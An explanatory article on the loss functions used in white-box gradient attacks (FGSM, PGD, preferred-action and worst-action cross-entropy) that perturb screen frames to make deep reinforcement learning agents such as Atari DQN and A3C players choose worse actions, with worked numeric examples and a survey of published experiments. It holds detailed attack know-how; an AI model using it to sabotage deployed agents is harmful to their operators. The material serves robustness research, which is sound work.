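# Loss functions for gradient attacks on discrete-action deep reinforcement learning policies

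## How changing one frame changes a discrete action

Deep reinforcement learning trains neural networks to act, for example to play a video game from the picture on the screen. A gradient attack adds a small disturbance to the picture so that the network picks a worse move. The attack is "white-box" because the attacker has a copy of the network, and the attacker works backwards from the network's output to find which way to change each pixel. This calculation needs a loss function, which turns the output into a single number that the attacker tries to raise or lower.

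*Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (Huang, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) reports some of the earliest attacks of this kind, on agents trained with three algorithms to play four Atari games. In many cases, changing each pixel by at most 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, cut the agent's score by half or more. Brightness steps in an 8-bit image are about 0.004, so rounding the altered frame to 8 bits would restore the original.

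### States, returns and values

An agent acts in an environment in discrete steps. At each step, the agent takes an action a in the current state s and receives a reward r, and the environment moves to a new state. In Atari games, the reward is the change in score. The return from step t is the discounted sum of rewards, R_t = r_t + γr_{t+1} + γ²r_{t+2} + …, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A policy π is the agent's rule for choosing actions, and π(a|s) is the probability that the agent takes action a in state s.

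*Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues, 2016) gives the usual definitions of three further quantities that measure how good a state or an action is. The Q-value Q(s,a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. The state value V(s) is the expected return from s when the policy also chooses the first action, so it equals the average of the Q-values weighted by the policy's probabilities. The advantage is the difference, A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s). When a position is hopeless whatever the agent does, every Q-value is low but every advantage is close to zero.

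In Atari, the agent cannot read the emulator's memory, which holds the real state of the game. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) gave their network only the screen, shrunk to 84 × 84 grey pixels. A single frame cannot show which way a ball is moving, so they stacked the last four, making 28,224 input numbers. The games had between 4 and 18 possible actions. Papers on attacks generally write s for both the state of the game and the unaltered stack of frames that comes from it.

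### How the network's output becomes an action

The 2013 system is a deep Q-network (DQN). Its last layer outputs an estimated Q-value for each action, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. After training, this process is deterministic.

The other large family learns the policy itself. A3C, the algorithm in the 2016 paper, trains a network with two heads. One estimates V(s), and the other outputs a raw score z_a, called a logit, for each action. A softmax turns the logits into probabilities, π(a|s) = exp(z_a) / Σ_b exp(z_b), and the agent samples its action from that distribution. A2C (a synchronous version of A3C), TRPO and PPO update the network differently, but their agents normally choose discrete actions the same way.

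A small shift in the logits makes a softmax agent slightly more likely to err, whereas the same shift in a DQN's Q-values does not change its action until another action overtakes the top one. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) state in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* that the total variation distance, a measure of how far two distributions differ, is either 0 or 1 between a DQN's clean and perturbed policies. This distance has a zero gradient almost everywhere, so it gives the attacker no direction to follow. Huang and colleagues solved this by computing the attack with a softmax over the Q-values, at temperature 1, while the DQN still chose the action with the highest Q-value. The same formulas then cover both kinds of agent, with z standing for logits or Q-values.

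### The true state and the altered input

The attacker changes neither the weights of the attacked agent, or victim policy, nor the game. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) breaks one step of such an attack into four events. The environment produces an observation, the attacker perturbs it, the agent picks an action from the perturbed version, and the environment applies that action to its unchanged state. Here s is the clean state and s + δ is the perturbed observation. The attacker must keep δ within a budget ε, most often a cap on the change to any single pixel (the ℓ∞ norm).

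In one of Huang and colleagues' attacks on Pong, the attacker could change a few pixels by a lot. The best perturbation added a fake ball below the real one in the agent's input, although the emulator's game still had only one ball. The agent had been about to make a good move, but it missed the real ball and lost the point.

The action probabilities come from s + δ, but the consequences come from s, so the expected value of the deceived agent's action is Σ_a π(a|s+δ) Q(s,a). Zhang and colleagues explain that the attacker should not target V(s+δ), even though an actor-critic network already outputs V, because V(s+δ) is the value of the state shown in the altered frame, not the state the agent is in. A perturbation could lower V(s+δ) while leaving every action probability unchanged, which would not reduce the agent's expected return.

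Their experiments on simulated robots, which have continuous actions, partly support this. On Walker2d, lowering V reduced a standard PPO agent's reward only from 4,620 to 4,589, while an attack with the same budget that used a Q-function learned from the agent's behaviour reduced it to 914. On Hopper, lowering V reduced the reward from 3,168 to 1,799, and the Q-based attack reduced it to 779.

Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, describe perturbing an observation as changing the policy. When an attacker changes s to s + δ, the effect on the environment is the same as if π(·|s) had been replaced with π(·|s+δ). The perturbation is an image with thousands of entries, but it affects the game only through the action probabilities, of which there are at most 18.

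### Why the attacker needs a substitute for return

The attacker wants the victim's return to be as low as possible. Zhang and colleagues write the value of a state under attack as

Ṽ(s) = Σ_a π(a|s+δ) Σ_{s'} p(s'|s,a) [R(s,a,s') + γṼ(s')],

where p gives the probability of each next state, R is the reward, and Ṽ(s') is the value of the next state with the attack still running. A white-box attacker can compute the first factor, π(a|s+δ), and differentiate it with respect to every pixel. The rest is out of reach. In the setting that Sun and colleagues call typical, the attacker knows the policy but not the dynamics of the environment, and can only watch states, actions and rewards go by. Owning a copy of the emulator would not supply the missing gradient either, because the emulator takes a discrete button press and returns a new screen, with no derivative connecting the two. An attacker can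 learn from trial and error which disturbances pay off over many steps, at much greater cost; a gradient attack in its usual form does not.

A gradient attack uses a surrogate loss, which the attacker can compute from the network at the current step and which should fall or rise with the return. The idea comes from image classification. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) describes an attacker that maximises a surrogate function within the budget to make the classifier give a wrong label. The wrong label is all that attacker needs, but an attack on a game-playing agent must also lower the return, and a changed action may lower it a great deal or not at all.

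### From the loss to the pixels

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced for image classifiers, requires the least computation of any way to use a loss. It needs one forward and one backward pass through the network. FGSM approximates the loss L as linear near the current input. Under this approximation, an attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of ε raises the loss most by shifting every pixel by ε in the direction that increases it, so δ = ε · sign(∇L). To lower the loss, the attacker uses a minus sign. The loss therefore affects the perturbation only through the sign of each gradient entry. The predicted change in the loss is ε times the sum of the absolute gradient entries, so tiny changes to 28,224 inputs can add up to a large change in the loss.

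Networks are nonlinear, so a stronger attack takes many small steps. Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats x ← P(x + η∇L(x)), where x starts at or near the clean input, η is the step size and P moves the result back inside the budget if it falls outside. Under an ℓ∞ budget, each step normally uses the sign of the gradient, as in FGSM. The attacker recomputes the gradient at every new point, so the loss sets the direction of every step, but this takes tens or hundreds of passes per decision. Zhang and colleagues ran ten steps per decision against a DQN playing Pong, with a budget of 1/255 per pixel. The agent's score fell from 21, the maximum, to −21, the minimum.

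### Logit weights

If a loss depends on the altered frame only through the network's action logits z_a, the chain rule gives its gradient with respect to the frame as ∇L = Σ_a (∂L/∂z_a) ∇z_a. Each ∇z_a is an image-sized array containing the derivative of action a's logit with respect to each pixel. These arrays depend on the network and the current input, not on the loss. If a loss also uses clean-state Q-values, those are constants and add no terms to the gradient.

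The direction of attack is therefore Σ_a w_a ∇z_a, where the coefficients w_a are the logit weights. If the attacker maximises the loss, w_a = ∂L/∂z_a; if the attacker minimises it, w_a = −∂L/∂z_a. In both cases, the attack pushes an action's logit up if its weight is positive and down if its weight is negative. Croce and Hein write the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, the standard loss for classifiers, in this form.

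Many losses depend on the logits only through the softmax probabilities. Raising z_a increases π_a at the rate π_a(1 − π_a) and decreases every other π_b at the rate π_a π_b. Adding the same constant to all the logits leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the weights that such a loss places on the logits sum to zero. The weights of a loss built on a raw Q-value need not sum to zero, so the attack may use part of its budget to shift all the Q-values together, which does not change the chosen action.

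FGSM keeps only the signs of the gradient, so in exact arithmetic doubling all the weights gives the same disturbance, and only their proportions matter. The change in each logit depends on the logits' gradients as well as the weights. After a small plain gradient step of size η, the logit of action b changes by about η Σ_a w_a (∇z_a · ∇z_b). If two actions respond to the same pixels in the same way, an attack that raises one logit will also raise the other, whatever the other's weight.

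### A three-action example

Suppose a softmax policy has three actions, with logits of 2, 1 and 0 at the clean state. Its network outputs logits and perhaps a state value, but no Q-values, so the Q-values below come from a critic, a second network trained to estimate them. In a DQN, the logit and Q-value columns would be the same. The state value is the average of the Q-values weighted by the policy's action probabilities, 0.665 × 5 + 0.245 × 4 + 0.090 × 0, or about 4.305. Subtracting it from each Q-value gives the advantages.

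| Action | Logit | Probability | Clean Q-value | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (preferred) | 2 | 0.665 | 5 | 0.695 |
| Second | 1 | 0.245 | 4 | −0.305 |
| Third | 0 | 0.090 | 0 | −4.305 |

The second action is nearly harmless, and it is easier to induce than the disastrous third action because its logit is only one unit below the top logit, while the third action's is two units below.

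Suppose the logits move independently and the attacker's budget allows a shift of half a unit in each of two logits. Weights of (−1, 1, 0) bring the logits to (1.5, 1.5, 0). The first two actions are now tied, and an agent that always takes the top action would lose one point of expected return if it switched to the second. An agent that samples from its probabilities has an expected value of about 4.05, down from 4.305. Weights of (−1, 0, 1) bring the logits to (1.5, 1, 0.5). The first action still leads by half a unit, so the agent that takes the top action does not change its action, but the sampling agent's expected value falls further, to about 3.76.

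## Lowering the probability of the preferred action

An attacker can make an agent err by lowering the probability of its preferred action. Huang and colleagues took their loss for this from image classification. Training a classifier minimises the cross-entropy −Σ_a y_a log π_a, where π_a is the probability the network gives label a, and y is a one-hot distribution, with all its weight on the correct label. Someone attacking the classifier maximises this cross-entropy.

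A game frame comes with no correct label, so Huang and colleagues used the network's own answer. Their y puts all its weight on the action that the policy rates highest at the clean state. Every other term of the sum disappears, which leaves

L = −log π(a*|s+δ).

The attacker maximises the preferred-action cross-entropy, −log π(a*|s+δ). Sun and colleagues, who call the attack MinBest, write the goal as minimising π(a*|s+δ) itself. The two goals have the same solution because a logarithm rises with its argument. Their gradients differ in size only by the positive factor π(a*|s+δ), which is the same for every pixel, so FGSM, which uses only the gradient's sign, produces the same perturbation from either.

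The formula does not include reward. Huang and colleagues connect it to return by explicitly assuming that the policy performs well at the task, so its highest-weighted action is the optimal one. If the agent plays badly, pushing it off its first choice might help it. They attacked only policies that scored within 80% of the maximum at the end of training, which makes the assumption reasonable over a whole game, though not for every frame.

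### Where the push goes

In terms of the logits, the loss is L = −z_{a*} + log Σ_b exp(z_b). The first term has a derivative of −1 for the preferred action and 0 for the others. The derivative of the second term with respect to z_a is exp(z_a) / Σ_b exp(z_b), which is π_a. The logit weights are therefore

w_a = π_a − 1[a = a*],

where 1[a = a*] equals 1 for the preferred action and 0 for every other action. The attack pushes the preferred action down with a weight of 1 − π_{a*}, and pushes every other action up in proportion to the probability it already has.

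In the three-action example, the probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, so the weights are (−0.335, +0.245, +0.090). The second action gets 73% of the upward push, although choosing it would lose the agent only one point. The third action, which would lose it five points, gets 27%. These shares depend on the policy's probabilities and not on the Q-values, so the direction of the attack would be the same even if the third action's Q-value were −1,000.

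Repeated steps make the imbalance worse, because an action that gains probability also gains weight. Suppose again that the logits move independently, and that each step adds half of each action's current weight to its logit.

| Steps | Probability of first action | Second | Third | Loss | Expected Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 | 0.41 | 4.31 |
| 3 | 0.426 | 0.451 | 0.123 | 0.85 | 3.93 |
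| 6 | 0.113 | 0.776 | 0.110 | 2.18 | 3.67 |
| 9 | 0.010 | 0.948 | 0.043 | 4.65 | 3.84 |

An agent that always takes the top action switches to the second action at the third step. It loses one point, and no more with further steps. For an agent that samples its actions, the expected value falls until the sixth step and then rises back towards 4, because probability also starts to move from the third action to the second. The loss rises throughout, so a stronger optimiser would reach a higher loss while doing less damage.

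An attacker who uses PGD also has to keep a* fixed at the action the policy prefers in the clean state. If the code recomputed the top action at each step, it would switch to the second action after the third step and start lowering its probability, which would help the first action become the most probable again.

### Softmax and temperature for a DQN

Against a DQN, Huang and colleagues computed this loss from their softmax over the Q-values, at a temperature of 1. With a general temperature T, the probabilities are π_a = exp(Q_a/T) / Σ_b exp(Q_b/T), and the logit weights are (π_a − 1[a = a*]) / T. Dividing by T rescales all the weights equally and so does not alter an FGSM perturbation, but the temperature still matters because it changes the probabilities π_a.

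Take a DQN with the example's Q-values of 5, 4 and 0. The table leaves out the common factor 1/T.

| Temperature | Weight of first action | Second | Third | Second action's share of the upward push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −0.660 | +0.337 | +0.323 | 51% |
| 10 | −0.602 | +0.360 | +0.242 | 60% |
| 1 | −0.273 | +0.268 | +0.005 | 98% |
| 0.1 | −0.000045 | +0.000045 | about 2 × 10⁻²² | nearly 100% |

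At a high temperature, the attack pushes all the alternatives up about equally. At a low temperature, it works almost entirely on the gap between the top two actions. No temperature makes it favour the third action for being the worst. (As the temperature falls further, the weights shrink until the computer rounds them to zero, which is a separate problem.)

Multiplying every Q-value by ten has the same effect on the probabilities as dividing the temperature by ten, so the bottom row also gives the probabilities and the shares of the push for a temperature of 1 and Q-values of 50, 40 and 0. The effect of a temperature of 1 therefore depends on the scale of the rewards. If a designer multiplies all rewards by ten, the best way to play stays the same, but the same attack on the resulting DQN would push in a different direction.

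The gaps between a DQN's Q-values can be very small. Wang, Schaul and colleagues (2015), in *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, report that on the game Seaquest the best and second-best actions of a trained agent differed by about 0.04 on average, while the average state value was about 15. The softmax depends only on differences between Q-values, so the shared 15 has no effect, and a gap of 0.04 makes the preferred action only 1.04 times as probable as the runner-up. If the other actions are about as close, the distribution over Seaquest's 18 actions is nearly uniform, and the weights are about −17/18 for the preferred action and +1/18 for each of the others. The attack then pushes the preferred action's Q-value down and the others up about equally, so the example's heavy bias towards the runner-up mostly disappears.

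The same loss at the same temperature can lower the preferred action's Q-value relative to all the other actions almost equally on one DQN, and mainly relative to a single competing action on another. A table of scores would list both under the same loss name, which complicates comparisons across agents.

### The experiments of 2017

Huang and colleagues tested the loss on Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders, with agents trained by DQN, TRPO and A3C. All agents had the same convolutional network up to the output. For each game-algorithm pair, they trained five policies from different random starting weights and attacked up to three that met the 80% threshold. Some pairs, such as A3C on Seaquest, had only one such policy. Each reported score is an average over ten games, which is enough to show a collapse in score but not to rank agents whose scores are close.

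The attack worked against every algorithm and in every game, and the budget of 0.001 per pixel was often enough to halve the score. DQN agents were the most vulnerable under this per-pixel limit, especially on Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. The paper does not test why, but one possible reason is that a DQN switches actions completely once another action ranks highest, whereas a TRPO or A3C agent still samples the action it originally preferred some of the time.

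They also held the loss fixed and changed the norm that limits the perturbation. The ℓ1 norm caps the sum of all pixel changes, and they set this cap to the largest total change the per-pixel attack could make, which is ε times the number of inputs. With 28,224 inputs and ε = 0.001, the total is about 28, enough to turn 28 input values from black to white. For the same ε, the ℓ1 attack caused the largest drops in score. The choice of norm can therefore matter a great deal, so a comparison of losses has to hold it fixed.

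Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into Adversarial Attacks on Deep Policies*, independently used the same loss at about the same time, on an A3C agent playing Pong from 42 × 42 pixel frames. They compared it with random noise drawn uniformly between 0 and a maximum β. Noise with β up to 0.02 hardly affected the agent, while β of at least 0.05 severely reduced its score. FGSM succeeded at 0.001 and 0.005. The agent tolerated random changes several times larger than these, so the damage comes from the direction that the loss supplies.

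They also varied when the attack ran. Perturbing only every tenth frame, with ε = 0.001, had little effect. Computing a new perturbation every tenth frame and reusing it on the nine frames in between worked as well as computing one for every frame. A perturbation that lowers the preferred action's probability on one frame evidently remains harmful on the next several frames, even though the ball has moved.

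In another version, Kos and Song attacked only when the agent's own estimate of the state value was above 1.4, reasoning that the agent was then close to scoring. This used about 120 perturbations per game and worked much better than perturbing every tenth frame, which used about 125. The value threshold partly compensates for a weakness of preferred-action cross-entropy, which doesn't distinguish frames where the choice of action matters from frames where it doesn't. It is only a rough substitute, because even in a high-value state the agent may lose nothing by taking a different action.

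### What later evaluations kept

Both sets of results come from single gradient steps, and neither paper tried a second loss. Huang and colleagues attacked only undefended agents, while Kos and Song also retrained their agent on random noise or FGSM perturbations, after which it withstood some FGSM attacks. The loss is still used, but usually with a stronger search. Schott and colleagues list the 2017 attack among the image-classification methods applied unchanged to reinforcement learning, and they describe a later variant that carries momentum from one frame to the next.

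Recent Atari evaluations still report MinBest by name. *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (2025) gives scores under MinBest and PGD in separate columns, with a budget of 1/255 per pixel. A standard DQN scores zero on Freeway and RoadRunner under both. MinBest is a loss, while PGD is a search method that can be run on MinBest or any other loss, so readers have to look up which loss was used for the PGD scores.

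In *RoAd-RL*, Mohan, Kriegl and Schön (2026) present a software library for testing agents on a lunar-lander game and a simulated motorway. Its FGSM and PGD attacks maximise what they call the policy loss. By default, PGD takes ten steps, each a tenth of the budget. They credit the 2017 work with the first systematic demonstration that such policies are vulnerable.

Surviving this kind of attack is no longer strong evidence that an agent is robust. In *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) count MinBest and PGD among the state-of-the-art attacks, but write that the best recent defences withstand them. They attribute this to the pixel budget, because small changes to each pixel can barely alter what a picture shows. In their driving simulator, a PGD attack with a budget of 15/255 covered the image in visible noise but left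 the pedestrians where they were. If they are right, changing the loss would not make the attack work against these defences, because the same budget would impose the same limit. The choice of loss still matters against undefended agents, where small budgets are enough.

### When the second choice is harmless

Within a year, Pattanaik, Liu and colleagues (2017) raised the main objection to the loss. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks*, they argue that making the best action less likely need not make the worst action more likely. Unlike an image classifier, which has no worst label, an agent has a worst action, and their definition of an attack requires that action to become more likely. Sun and colleagues later proved that in some environments, no perturbation that minimises the preferred action's probability gives the lowest possible return.

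Pattanaik and colleagues also report that their own attack, which aims at the lowest-valued action, did more damage than the 2017 attack on two small control tasks, cart-pole and mountain car. This supports the objection less than it seems to. Cart-pole has only two actions, so the second-best action is also the worst. Both losses then push the two logits in the same direction, and the difference in damage must have another cause. A likely cause is that their attack tries several distances along the gradient and keeps the altered state whose resulting action has the lowest Q-value. Random noise with the same check also beat the 2017 attack. The experiment therefore shows the benefit of consulting the Q-values before choosing a perturbation, but not how much the loss contributed.

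The objection has a firmer basis in Pong, where Kos and Song checked the six actions by hand and found only three different effects: move up, move down and do nothing. Suppose a policy gives 0.5 to one "down" button, 0.4 to a duplicate "down" button and 0.1 to doing nothing. The weights are (−0.5, +0.4, +0.1), so 80% of the upward push goes to a button that moves the paddle exactly as before. An attacker who knows about the duplicates could treat them as one action and maximise −log(0.5 + 0.4). The weights would become about (−0.056, −0.044, +0.1), which lowers both "down" buttons and raises only the action with a different effect. Both 2017 papers instead put the whole one-hot weight on a single button.

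Preferred-action cross-entropy favours the error that is easiest to cause, which may be as good for the attacker as the worst error when any mistake does serious harm. When the ball in Pong is about to pass the paddle, for example, every move except the right one loses the point, so it does not matter which wrong move the attacker causes. Wang and colleagues describe the same pattern in the driving game Enduro, where steering matters a great deal with a car immediately ahead and hardly at all on an empty road. On the empty road, no choice of loss can do much harm through a single action. The objection to preferred-action cross-entropy applies to frames where one wrong action does little harm and another does a great deal.

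Such frames do not seem to dominate in the games researchers have tested. In six of the seven games in Sun and colleagues' comparison, the loss lowered DQN scores more than targeting the lowest-valued action did.

Repeated perturbation may be a second reason why pushing an agent towards its second-best action can be so damaging. In Seaquest, the average gap between the Q-values of the best and second-best actions is 0.04 against a state value of 15, so taking the second-best action once lowers the expected return by about 0.3%. That seems too little to explain a collapse, but it applies only if the agent plays normally from the next step on. Huang and colleagues perturbed every frame, so their agents could not recover.

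## Raising the probability of the lowest-valued action

Pattanaik and colleagues define an adversarial attack as any perturbation that makes the agent more likely to take the worst action, a_w, which is the action with the lowest Q-value in the current state. The attacker therefore chooses the target action in advance, whereas an attacker who only pushes the agent off its preferred action does not control which action replaces it. The definition needs an estimate of every action's value, so they restrict it to agents trained with a value function. They also assume that training has brought the Q-values close to optimal, though they acknowledge that nobody has proved this for neural networks in general.

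### What the theorem proves

Their Theorem 1 proposes the worst-action cross-entropy,

J = −log π(a_w|s+δ).

The one-hot distribution now has all its weight on a_w instead of a*, and the attacker minimises the loss. The whole proof is that the perturbation minimising J also maximises π(a_w|s+δ), the probability that an attack must raise by definition. In the three-page version presented at the AAMAS conference in 2018, Pattanaik and colleagues repeat the theorem, in which they call the resulting attack optimal.

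The attack is optimal by that definition, but return does not appear in the proof. Suppose that the attacker in the three-action example can produce only two perturbations. One changes the action probabilities from (0.665, 0.245, 0.090) to (0.80, 0.10, 0.10), and the other changes them to (0.10, 0.81, 0.09). An attacker who followed the theorem would choose the first perturbation, which minimises J because it gives the worst action a probability of 0.10 rather than 0.09. That choice would help the agent by raising the expected Q-value from 4.305 to 4.40, since most of the probability taken from the second action goes to the first action. The second perturbation would lower the expected Q-value to 3.74.

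A later restatement, *Supplementary for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks* (2019), does connect the loss to value. It allows any divergence between the one-hot distribution and the policy, and argues that minimising the divergence makes the two identical. The agent would then always take a_w, and its value would fall to the lowest Q-value in that state. But the attacker's budget may be too small to achieve this, and a softmax over finite Q-values never gives any action a probability of exactly 1.

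The lowest Q-value is also the value of one bad action followed by optimal play. The same document derives a different worst case for an attack that continues. This worst case, like Zhang and colleagues' Ṽ, includes the effect of further attacks, so the action that leads to the lowest return may not be a_w.

### Where the push goes

The derivative of J with respect to z_a is π_a − 1[a = a_w], by the same steps as for preferred-action cross-entropy. The attacker minimises J, so the logit weights have the opposite sign:

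w_a = 1[a = a_w] − π_a.

In the example, the weights are (−0.665, −0.245, +0.910). The attack pushes up the worst action and pushes down every other action in proportion to its probability. The second action therefore has a weight of −0.245, whereas preferred-action cross-entropy gives it +0.245.

The next table repeats the earlier exercise for this loss, with the same step rule.

| Steps | Probability of first action | Second | Third | Loss | Expected Q-value |
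|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 | 2.41 | 4.31 |
| 3 | 0.373 | 0.221 | 0.405 | 0.90 | 2.75 |
| 6 | 0.190 | 0.133 | 0.676 | 0.39 | 1.49 |
| 9 | 0.116 | 0.087 | 0.796 | 0.23 | 0.93 |

With worst-action cross-entropy, the expected Q-value falls as the loss falls, and a stronger optimiser does more damage. An agent that always takes the top action switches straight to the third action at the third step and loses five points. Preferred-action cross-entropy also needs three steps to change the top action, but by then it has moved no logit by more than about 0.6, while worst-action cross-entropy has moved the third logit by 1.23.

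For a DQN with softmax temperature T, the weights are (1[a = a_w] − π_a) / T. With Q-values of 5, 4 and 0, the weights without the factor 1/T are about (−0.34, −0.34, +0.68) at T = 100 and (−0.73, −0.27, +1.00) at T = 1. The temperature changes how the first two actions share the downward push, but the upward push always goes to the third. Rescaling the rewards therefore alters this attack less than it alters preferred-action cross-entropy.

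The Q-values affect the weights only by determining which action is a_w (and, in a DQN, through the softmax). If the third action's Q-value came from a separate critic and were 3.9 instead of 0, the weights would be the same, although the agent could then lose little more than one point from the attack. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking*, measure how much a state is worth attacking by the gap between its highest and lowest Q-values, which is 5 in the example. Among many states they sampled from a DQN playing Pong, the one with the largest gap had the agent's paddle close to the ball. They use the gap to decide which states a defence should protect most, but an attacker could also use it to decide when to attack.

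### The algorithm

Pattanaik and colleagues do not simply follow the gradient of J. They attack a double DQN, which keeps a second, slowly updated copy of its network, called the target network, to reduce overestimated Q-values during training. At each decision, their attack works as follows:

1. The attacker finds the agent's preferred action at the clean state and looks up its value in the target network.
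2. The attacker applies a softmax to the target network's Q-values, computes the gradient of J with respect to the state, and divides it by its Euclidean length so that only the direction remains.
3. The attacker draws a random step length from a beta distribution and moves the state that far against the gradient.
4. The attacker feeds this candidate to the agent's network, sees which action the agent would take, and looks up that action's value at the clean state.
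5. After repeating the third and fourth steps several times, the attacker keeps the candidate whose action has the lowest clean-state value.

(The pseudocode takes the budget ε as an input but never multiplies the step by it, which is presumably a slip, since the version with random noise does.)

The attack computes the gradient only once, so all the candidates lie on one line. For the DQN with Q-values of 5, 4 and 0 at a temperature of 1, suppose the Q-values move independently. Adding twice the weights to the Q-values leaves the first action with the highest value, while adding 2.5 times the weights makes the second action highest and adding 3.5 times makes the third highest. An attack aimed at the worst action can therefore produce the same harmless error as preferred-action cross-entropy if its step is too short. The longest step does the most damage in this example, but a real network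 is not linear, and a long step may overshoot the region where the gradient is informative. Checking several step lengths protects against both failures.

The check compares the values of the actions the agent would actually take, so for a single step it is closer to the attacker's goal than the loss is. It resembles minimising the expected-Q loss by trial and error.

### What the experiments can separate

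Pattanaik and colleagues tested their attack on Cart-Pole, in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, and Mountain Car, in which it rocks an underpowered car up a hill. They ran no Atari games. The agents see a few numbers, such as positions and speeds, and not a picture, and the budget limits the Euclidean length of the perturbation. Four attacks took part:

| Attack | Direction of the perturbation | Value check on candidates | Damage |
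|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-based | Worst-action cross-entropy | Yes | Most |
| Naive sampling | Random | Yes | Second |
| Gradient descent | Worst-action cross-entropy | No | Less than naive sampling |
| Huang and colleagues | Preferred-action cross-entropy | No | Less than naive sampling |

Their plots scale reward and perturbation size to a maximum of 1. The text and captions rank the attacks but give no scores, so the size of the differences is hard to judge.

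The gradient-descent attack took as many steps as the other attacks took samples, and used the final state without checking the value of the resulting action. Although it used the new loss, it did worse than random noise with that check. On these tasks, the check mattered more than having a gradient. The loss also helped, because the gradient-based attack beat naive sampling and both used the check. The paper did not test preferred-action cross-entropy with the check, which would have shown whether the worst action is a better target than the preferred one.

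How well random sampling works probably depends on the size of the input. Cart-Pole's state has four numbers and Mountain Car's has two, so a modest number of random samples covers the neighbourhood of a state fairly well. An Atari agent has thousands of inputs, and small random noise hardly affected the one that Kos and Song attacked. If none of the random samples changes the action, checking them doesn't produce a successful attack, so the gradient is likely to matter much more in Atari than it did here.

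Pattanaik and colleagues also attacked agents whose Q-function was a weighted sum of radial basis functions, which are smooth and bell-shaped, placed on a coarse grid with three bins per dimension for Cart-Pole and four for Mountain Car. These agents were harder to fool than those using deep networks. They suggest that deep networks, which are piecewise linear, change more abruptly between nearby states, but they did not test this explanation.

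### Whose Q-values decide which action is worst

An A3C agent has no Q-values with which to rank its actions. Pattanaik and colleagues say their definition covers A3C, but an attacker would have to train a separate critic to apply it. Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss*, avoid this by treating the A3C agent's least probable action as its worst. However, the least probable action can easily differ from the worst one. A Pong agent may give almost no probability to an action that has the same effect as the one it prefers, and an attack that targeted the least probable action might then use its whole budget to make the agent switch between the two, which does no harm.

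Even a DQN may be wrong about its worst action. During training, a DQN mostly takes the action it rates highest and occasionally takes a random one to explore. By the end of training, Oikarinen and colleagues' agents chose randomly 5% of the time, or 1% on RoadRunner. At a rate of 1% in a game with 18 actions, an agent randomly tries each action about once every 1,800 steps. The network can generalise from similar states, but it gets far less feedback about bad actions than about good ones. Errors in ranking the worst actions also do the agent no harm in normal play, because it never chooses them.

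Choosing the action with the lowest estimated value makes estimation errors worse. If several actions have nearly the same true value, the one with the lowest estimate is probably the one the network underestimates most. Double DQN addresses the opposite problem, overestimation from taking the maximum of noisy estimates. When Q-values are as close together as they are on average in Seaquest, estimation error may largely determine which action the attacker treats as the worst.

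Robust training can distort the Q-values further. Oikarinen and colleagues examined SA-DQN, Zhang and colleagues' defence, which trains the network to keep the Q-value of its chosen action at least 1 above the others under perturbation, even when the natural Q-values differ by less than 1. To create this gap, the network has to raise the highest value and lower the others. In an episode of Freeway, the SA-DQN agent consistently overestimated its Q-values, with a larger error than Oikarinen and colleagues' own agent. They did not examine whether the order of the lower-valued actions also changed. If it did, the targets used in worst-action cross-entropy would be less well chosen for this defended agent than for an undefended one, and the agent would look more robust than it is.

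Even a perfectly accurate Q-function could rank the actions wrongly if the attack continues. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025) derives the gradient of the victim's full return with respect to the attacker's choices, in which each action's log-probability is weighted by its Q-value under continued attack. Suppose the example's second action takes the agent to the edge of a cliff. Its Q-value of 4 is correct if the agent then steps back, but if the attacker can induce one more wrong move there, the second action may be worse than the third.

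### Actions that the attacker can reach

The attacker may also be unable to make the agent choose the worst action. In the earlier example of a DQN with Q-values of 5, 4 and 0, an attacker following the weights for worst-action cross-entropy must shift the three Q-values by a Euclidean length of 4.0 to make the third action's value the highest. With preferred-action cross-entropy, a shift of 0.71 makes the second action's value the highest. An attacker limited to a shift between these two lengths may fail to change the agent's choice by targeting the worst action, but could have made the agent choose the second action, whose original Q-value is one point lower than the first's. This may partly explain why preferred-action cross-entropy did more damage in most of the games that Sun and colleagues tested.

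A better target is the lowest-valued action that some perturbation within the budget can induce. *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error* (2024) defines its strongest attack in this way, with the lowest clean-state Q-value as the criterion. Liang and colleagues write the set of reachable actions as

A_adv(s) = {a : π(s+δ) = a for some δ within the budget},

where π(s+δ) is the action that a deterministic agent takes on seeing s + δ. Finding this set exactly is hard for a neural network, so both they and Oikarinen and colleagues approximate it by bounding the network's outputs.

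The simplest method is interval bound propagation. If every input can change by at most ε, a neuron in the first layer that computes Σ w_i x_i + b can change by at most ε Σ |w_i|. This gives an interval for each neuron's output. The next layer takes these intervals as its inputs, and the calculation continues until every action has a lower and upper bound on its logit or Q-value. An action counts as possible if its upper bound is at least as high as the highest lower bound.

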